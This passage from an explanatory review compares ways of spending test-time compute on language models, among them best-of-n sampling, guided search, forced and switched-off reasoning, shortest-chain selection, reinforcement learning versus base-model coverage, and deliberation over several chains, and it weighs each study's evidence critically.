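On five harder tasks, with one run, the rates were 36.9% for best-of-n samples and 16.3% after training. Training cannot explain most of that gap, because the model scored only 17.5% in the training experiment before any update.

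Best-of-n also chose its program by timing every correct candidate, which a developer could do too, with extra runs. Without timing, a random correct program beat the standard version 59% of the time on the first five tasks. The correct program with the highest average probability did so 50% of the time, and the one with the lowest 80%. Galanti's team had chosen the most probable program, but a model trained mostly on ordinary code may assign fast GPU code a lower probability. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only five tasks with two runs each.

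Training in the kernel study also lasted only one to five updates, whereas TTT-Discover, a system for scientific problems, uses about 50 updates and 25,600 samples. In StarOR, adding temporary training to the same tree search raised average accuracy from 60.8% to 65.0%, although the updates took extra computation. The kernel study is therefore evidence only against test-time training with a few updates.

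### When structure pays

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that no single strategy was best across eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise found that the best strategy depended on the generator, the process reward model and the problem's difficulty.

Guided search can help most when complete solutions are rarely right but a verifier can check individual steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each right half the time, and one mistake ruins the answer. An independent sample is right about once in 1,000 attempts. With a perfect step checker, the model needs two tries per step on average, which is as much writing as two full solutions. If the checker also passes one wrong step in five, the finished solution is right 16% of the time, still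 far more often than the 0.1% from independent sampling. Improving the checker would then help more than making the search more elaborate.

The advantage largely disappears on easy problems. If the model gets each step right 98% of the time, a single sample is right 82% of the time, and a vote over a few samples can correct many of the remaining mistakes. Searching hard against an imperfect score can then do more harm than good, as Snell's results on easy questions showed.

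Revision and evolution need feedback that leads to a different and better attempt. A measured running time or a useful error message can provide it, but neither helps if the model repeats its last program. Starting several independent chains protects against this.

The best method also depends on how quickly candidates can be tested. When tests are slow and must run one at a time, a method that needs fewer candidates has the advantage. Independent sampling does better when thousands of tests can run at once.

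## Sampling and reranking against longer reasoning

A reasoning model puts extra compute into one output instead of many. Before it answers, it writes a long chain of thought, in which it may try several approaches, check its work and start again. Later attempts in the chain can build on earlier ones, unlike independent samples. But the model has to write the chain one token after another, so the user waits longer than for samples generated in parallel.

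Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning. For a problem x, the model π writes a chain of thought z and then an answer y. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, give the aim of the training as

maximise E[R(x, y)], with z drawn from π(· | x) and y from π(· | x, z).

The reward R(x, y) can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a program can check the answer against an answer key or a suite of tests. Because the reward depends on the answer and not on the chain, the model can develop any way of reasoning that leads to right answers. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a reasoning model's chains, which is called *distillation*.

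The candidates in best-of-n can be reasoning chains. Researchers have therefore compared one very long chain with several of ordinary length and, separately, reasoning with many short answers that don't use it.

### Forcing a chain to continue

Ghosal's team tested three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. To make a model reason longer, they replaced the marker that ends its reasoning with "Wait" each time it was about to stop. On GSM8K, the smallest model normally wrote 385 tokens of reasoning and got 82.2% of the problems right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. All three models showed the same rise and fall on GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2024.

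They then used the same 16,000 tokens to sample independent chains, about 41 per problem at the model's usual length, and took a majority vote. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10.1 points to about 92%, roughly 22 points above the single forced chain.

To find out why forcing failed, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they scatter. Between 385 and 6,136 tokens it rose from 0.23 to 2.79. They suggest that extra reasoning only spreads the answers out, and that a wider spread helps at first by chance. In their simplified model, the answers follow a bell curve whose centre lies a distance d from the best answer, and the reward is another bell curve around the best answer. If v is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is proportional to

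e^(−d²/2v) / √v,

which rises until v = d² and then falls. With d = 3, it is 0.01 at v = 1, 0.20 at v = 9 and 0.10 at v = 100.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion. Their model can't establish this, because it assumes that extra reasoning never moves the centre of the answer distribution towards the correct answer. A rise in accuracy from 82% to 87%, whatever its cause, is also useful to someone who needs the answer.

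The experiment shows that inserting "Wait" is a poor way to use 16,000 tokens on these small models, but it doesn't test a model that has learned through reinforcement learning when to continue or stop. Every chain in the winning vote was also a reasoning chain, so the result favours several chains over one but doesn't show that sampling beats reasoning.

### Switching the reasoning off

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, compared reasoning with short answers from the same model, a 32B version of Qwen distilled from R1. They switched the reasoning off by inserting a sentence stating that the thinking was finished, as Jedidi's team had done with a reranker. The model then wrote a solution without the long search that normally comes first. To equalise tokens, they stopped each output at a limit and made the model answer immediately.

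With 700 tokens, the model solved 51.3% of the problems from the 2023 AMC contest without reasoning and 28.9% with it. Much of this difference is probably because a chain of thought cut off at 700 tokens will often not have reached an answer. With about 3,500 tokens, reasoning gave the better single answer, but with two or more samples, coverage was higher without reasoning.

The strongest results for sampling came from formal theorem proving, where the proof checker Lean identifies every valid proof. Short samples without reasoning matched the accuracy of full reasoning with a quarter of the output tokens and a seventh of the delay.

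Without a checker, the advantage was much smaller. On AIME 2025, coverage was 53.7% without reasoning and 40.0% with it, but when a vote weighted by the model's confidence chose the answers, accuracy was 33.3% without reasoning and 30.0% with it, a difference of one problem in 30. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder mathematics problems, selecting among short samples scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for one full chain, and took a ninth of the time. Ma and colleagues do not claim that it used fewer total tokens.

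An ordinary Qwen model of the same size, with no reasoning training, did much worse than the distilled model on the proofs, the AIME problems and the programming tasks, even when the distilled model had its reasoning switched off. The training had therefore improved the short solutions too. The experiment shows that a reasoning model doesn't always need to write a long chain of thought, but not that sampling from an ordinary model can replace reasoning training.

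### Short and long chains for the same question

According to *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek found that R1's chains grew longer during training while its accuracy rose, and many researchers took this to mean that longer chains are better. Hassid's team sampled 20 chains per question from each of four reasoning models and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table gives the average accuracy they reported for each on three mathematics contests.

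| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Choosing the shortest chain is best-of-n with length as the reranker. It also saves computation, because a system can start k chains at once and stop the rest once the first m finish. Hassid and colleagues took a vote among those m chains and counted the abandoned chains' tokens too. With m = 3, their method beat an ordinary majority vote at every token budget. The lead was about two points for QwQ at 80,000 tokens per question and about four for DeepSeek-R1 at 100,000.

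Harder questions still needed longer chains. QwQ generated 8,400 tokens on average for the easiest third of questions and 22,300 for the hardest third. Its correct answers to the hardest third averaged 19,100 tokens, so a limit based on the easy questions would have cut off most of them.

A very long chain may be a sign that the model is failing rather than the cause. Words that suggest a change of direction, such as "wait" and "however", appeared an average of 352 times in R1-Distill-Qwen's wrong solutions and 95 times in its correct ones. A model that hasn't found a solution keeps searching, which makes the chain longer. Cutting that chain short would not necessarily produce a correct answer.

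Training on short chains gave weaker evidence that brevity itself helps. Hassid's team fine-tuned a 32B model on 1,000 problems, each paired with the shortest of ten reasoning chains. It averaged 57.9% on the three contests, compared with 56.3% after training on randomly chosen chains.

### Tasks with many dependent steps

Sampling has a clear weakness on tasks with many steps that each depend on the last. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this difficulty with a very simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words, then a list of words whose numbers it had to add up. Each step was easy, so the difficulty came from the length of the list.

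When models had to answer immediately, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100 and GPT-5 could add 2,176, both with at least 80% accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether voting could make up for not writing out reasoning. They had Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, keep a running total as it received two words per turn. One version wrote out its reasoning. The other took a vote among direct answers at each turn, with enough samples to use the same number of tokens. Voting did only slightly better than a single direct answer and much worse than written reasoning.

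Suppose a model adds ten numbers without writing anything down and gets each step right 70% of the time. Its total is right in 0.7^10, or 2.8%, of samples. Forty samples would contain the right total about once, among many scattered wrong ones, so a vote could not pick it out. If writing down each subtotal raises the accuracy of each step to 99.5%, a single sample is right 95% of the time.

A network could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel rather than in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the direct-answer test by having models multiply small matrices, a task believed to depend more on order. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices.

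The voting test used a single 12B model prompted to write out its reasoning, not one trained to reason by reinforcement learning. It also left out a third option, a vote over a few samples that each write down their subtotals. The result shows that many short samples can't replace all sequential work, but it doesn't show that one long chain is better than several chains of adequate length.

### Translation

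Translation involves few long calculations, so longer reasoning may help less. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) tested 12 reasoning models on texts that included literature, medical abstracts and sentences with ambiguous grammar. They varied the reasoning limit from zero to 2,000 tokens and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to score the translations from 0 to 100.

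For most of the general models, quality rose slightly with the first 100 or so tokens of reasoning and then levelled off. Switching Grok 3 Mini from its low to its high reasoning setting changed its average score by −0.06 when the judge saw a reference translation and by +0.03 when it didn't. Gains on some kinds of text cancelled out losses on others.

Forcing the models to continue hurt performance here too. Li and colleagues inserted a single "wait" when a model was about to stop, and tested eight models on four metrics at two token limits. This lowered 55 of the 64 scores.

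Longer reasoning did help models trained for the task. Three models fine-tuned on sentences with metaphors and similes translated similar sentences better as the reasoning limit rose to about 500 tokens. Above that limit, they didn't use the extra tokens and their scores stayed level. On whole literary documents, which were not in their training, they kept writing more reasoning as the limit rose, but their translations did not improve.

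Reasoning also helped models revise their own drafts. Without it, Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters often failed to improve their drafts or made them worse, but with 500 or 1,000 tokens of reasoning they usually improved them. The smallest model's results were erratic, and the 32B model could improve its drafts even without reasoning.

Correcting a draft takes more compute than translating once, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with sampling and reranking several translations. Tan and colleagues found that best-of-n kept raising neural metric scores up to 1,024 samples, but they used different models and texts from Li and colleagues. The two studies suggest that extra samples are the better use of compute for a general model translating directly, though neither tested this with equal compute.

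Reasoning may help so little because of how the models reason about translation. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that their reasoning is mostly linear, without revision or exploration of other translations. Training a model to draft a translation, check its meaning, improve its fluency and revise it selectively gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on translations.

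### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new kinds of problems, or it might make the model more likely to write solutions it could already produce occasionally. In the second case, repeated sampling from the original model would find those solutions too.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring coverage before and after training. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the original models, known as base models, overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 samples. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

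Training made the model more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve, but it also removed some rare successes. In one run, accuracy with a single sample rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while coverage with 256 samples fell, partly because the model's answers became less varied. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature to restore variety, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

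Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read the solutions to AIME problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. After they excluded one unclear case, five of six problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

Yue et al. (2025) trained models with six reinforcement learning algorithms and compared each trained model's accuracy on one sample with the base model's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 samples. Coverage was more than 40 percentage points higher in every case. Training had therefore captured only part of what the base model could achieve with 256 samples and a perfect reranker.

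That comparison assumes a perfect reranker. Without a reliable verifier, the trained model is the better generator, because a vote would usually miss the base model's rare right answers. The base model may be the better choice if the system has a proof checker or very good tests and can draw hundreds of samples. Cobbe and colleagues faced a similar choice in 2021 and stopped training their generator early to keep its samples varied.

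Distillation had a different effect from reinforcement learning. A 7B model distilled from R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples, presumably because it had learned solutions from a stronger model.

#### Objections

Reinforcement learning gets no useful signal from a problem if every attempt fails, because all the attempts receive the same reward. This could explain why the training Yue's team studied didn't teach models to solve new problems. A curriculum might help by starting with problems the model sometimes solves and moving to harder ones as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training or better exploration would do so.

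On long tasks, making success more likely can also amount to giving the model a new ability. If a base model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 2,000 steps without an error about twice in a billion attempts. If training raises this to 99.99% per step, the model succeeds 82% of the time. The training has only made correct steps more likely, yet nobody could get the same result by sampling from the base model. The benchmarks that Yue's team used could not reveal this kind of gain, because base models succeeded on them within a few hundred samples.

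### Reasoning over several chains

Reasoning and sampling also work together, as when OpenAI reranked o1's answers. *HEAVYSKILL* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that replaces the reranker with more reasoning. The system first generates 8 or 16 independent chains of reasoning. A second stage, called deliberation, shortens and shuffles the chains and gives them to a model, which compares them and writes a new answer. Unlike a reranker, this model can give an answer that none of the chains contained.

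The table shows some of Wang and colleagues' results with 16 chains. They ran deliberation four times and averaged the scores. BeyondAIME and HMMT are mathematics tests, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Average chain | Majority vote | Deliberation | Coverage of the chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BeyondAIME | 70.1% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5, HMMT | 89.8% | 86.7% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
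| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.6% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 97.5% |
| Claude 4.5, BeyondAIME | 59.4% | 70.0% | 68.3% | 83.4% |
| Claude 4.5, HMMT | 69.4% | 80.0% | 85.8% | 86.7% |
| Claude 4.5, GPQA Diamond | 81.5% | 78.8% | 81.7% | 94.9% |

Deliberation beat the vote in five of these six cases, though some differences amount to only one or two questions. The paper's claim that deliberation "consistently" outperforms best-of-n is too strong, because the vote did better for Claude on BeyondAIME and for GPT-OSS-20B on several tests. The vote was the only form of best-of-n on these tests, so the results don't show whether a trained verifier would have done as well as deliberation.

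Both methods used the same chains, but deliberation used more tokens because it has to read the chains and write more reasoning. If that reasoning is about as long as one chain, matching its compute would give the vote 17 chains instead of 16, plus a few more to cover the reading. Votes gain little from a few extra samples, so the extra compute probably doesn't explain a nine-point lead like GPT-5's on BeyondAIME.

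Some of the other claims rest on weaker evidence. According to the paper's text, deliberation raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on a programming test from 69.7% to 85.5%. But 85.5% is the share of problems where at least one of four deliberations was right, and the average accuracy of the four was 69.2%. Deliberation did not improve responses to open-ended chat requests.

One experiment suggests that comparing solutions takes a different skill from producing them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves only about 13% of AIME 2025 problems by itself, but it improved the results when it deliberated over chains from a 7B reasoning model. Repeating the deliberation raised average accuracy further but lowered the chance that at least one final answer was right. This is probably because the answers became more alike, as they do when models revise or debate.

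### Scaling beyond the compute used in training

Reasoning models differ in how far they can keep improving with more compute. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published by Forethought in November 2026, James Tillman distinguishes improvement within the range of compute a model used in training from improvement beyond it, which he calls *compute extrapolation*. For example, a model whose reasoning chains reached at most 100,000 tokens in training extrapolates if it is more accurate with a million tokens than with 100,000, but its scaling is bounded if its accuracy stops rising at 100,000.

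A single unusually long training task could distort this measure. Tillman therefore defines the boundary N so that tasks using no more than N operations each account for 99% of the training compute. He describes extrapolation with two numbers. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The *slope* is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain that the curve below N would predict. If that curve predicts a rise from 60% to 80% at ten times N, and the model reaches 70%, the slope there is 0.5.

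Tillman considers early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 bounded. He thinks labs began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before he wrote, and perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't easily check this, because labs don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training.

In Ghosal's test of forced lengthening, accuracy on GSM8K fell after about 1,100 tokens. A larger model distilled from R1 averaged about 11,000 tokens on the contest problems in Hassid's study. The models could write much longer chains when a problem required them, so the drop on easy problems isn't evidence of a general limit on length.

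When a model stops benefiting from a longer chain of reasoning, the simplest way to use more compute is to sample more chains. Majority voting requires no training, so it can use more chains than the model encountered in training, though coverage and the reranker still limit the gain. A model that extrapolates well to larger compute budgets can instead continue a single chain, so both options need testing at each budget.

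The equal-token experiments by Ghosal, Ma, Hassid and Sinha used models released by mid-2025, and *HEAVYSKILL* did not equalise tokens in its main tests of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of these experiments shows whether the frontier models of late 2026 would do better with one long chain or several shorter ones using the same total number of tokens.
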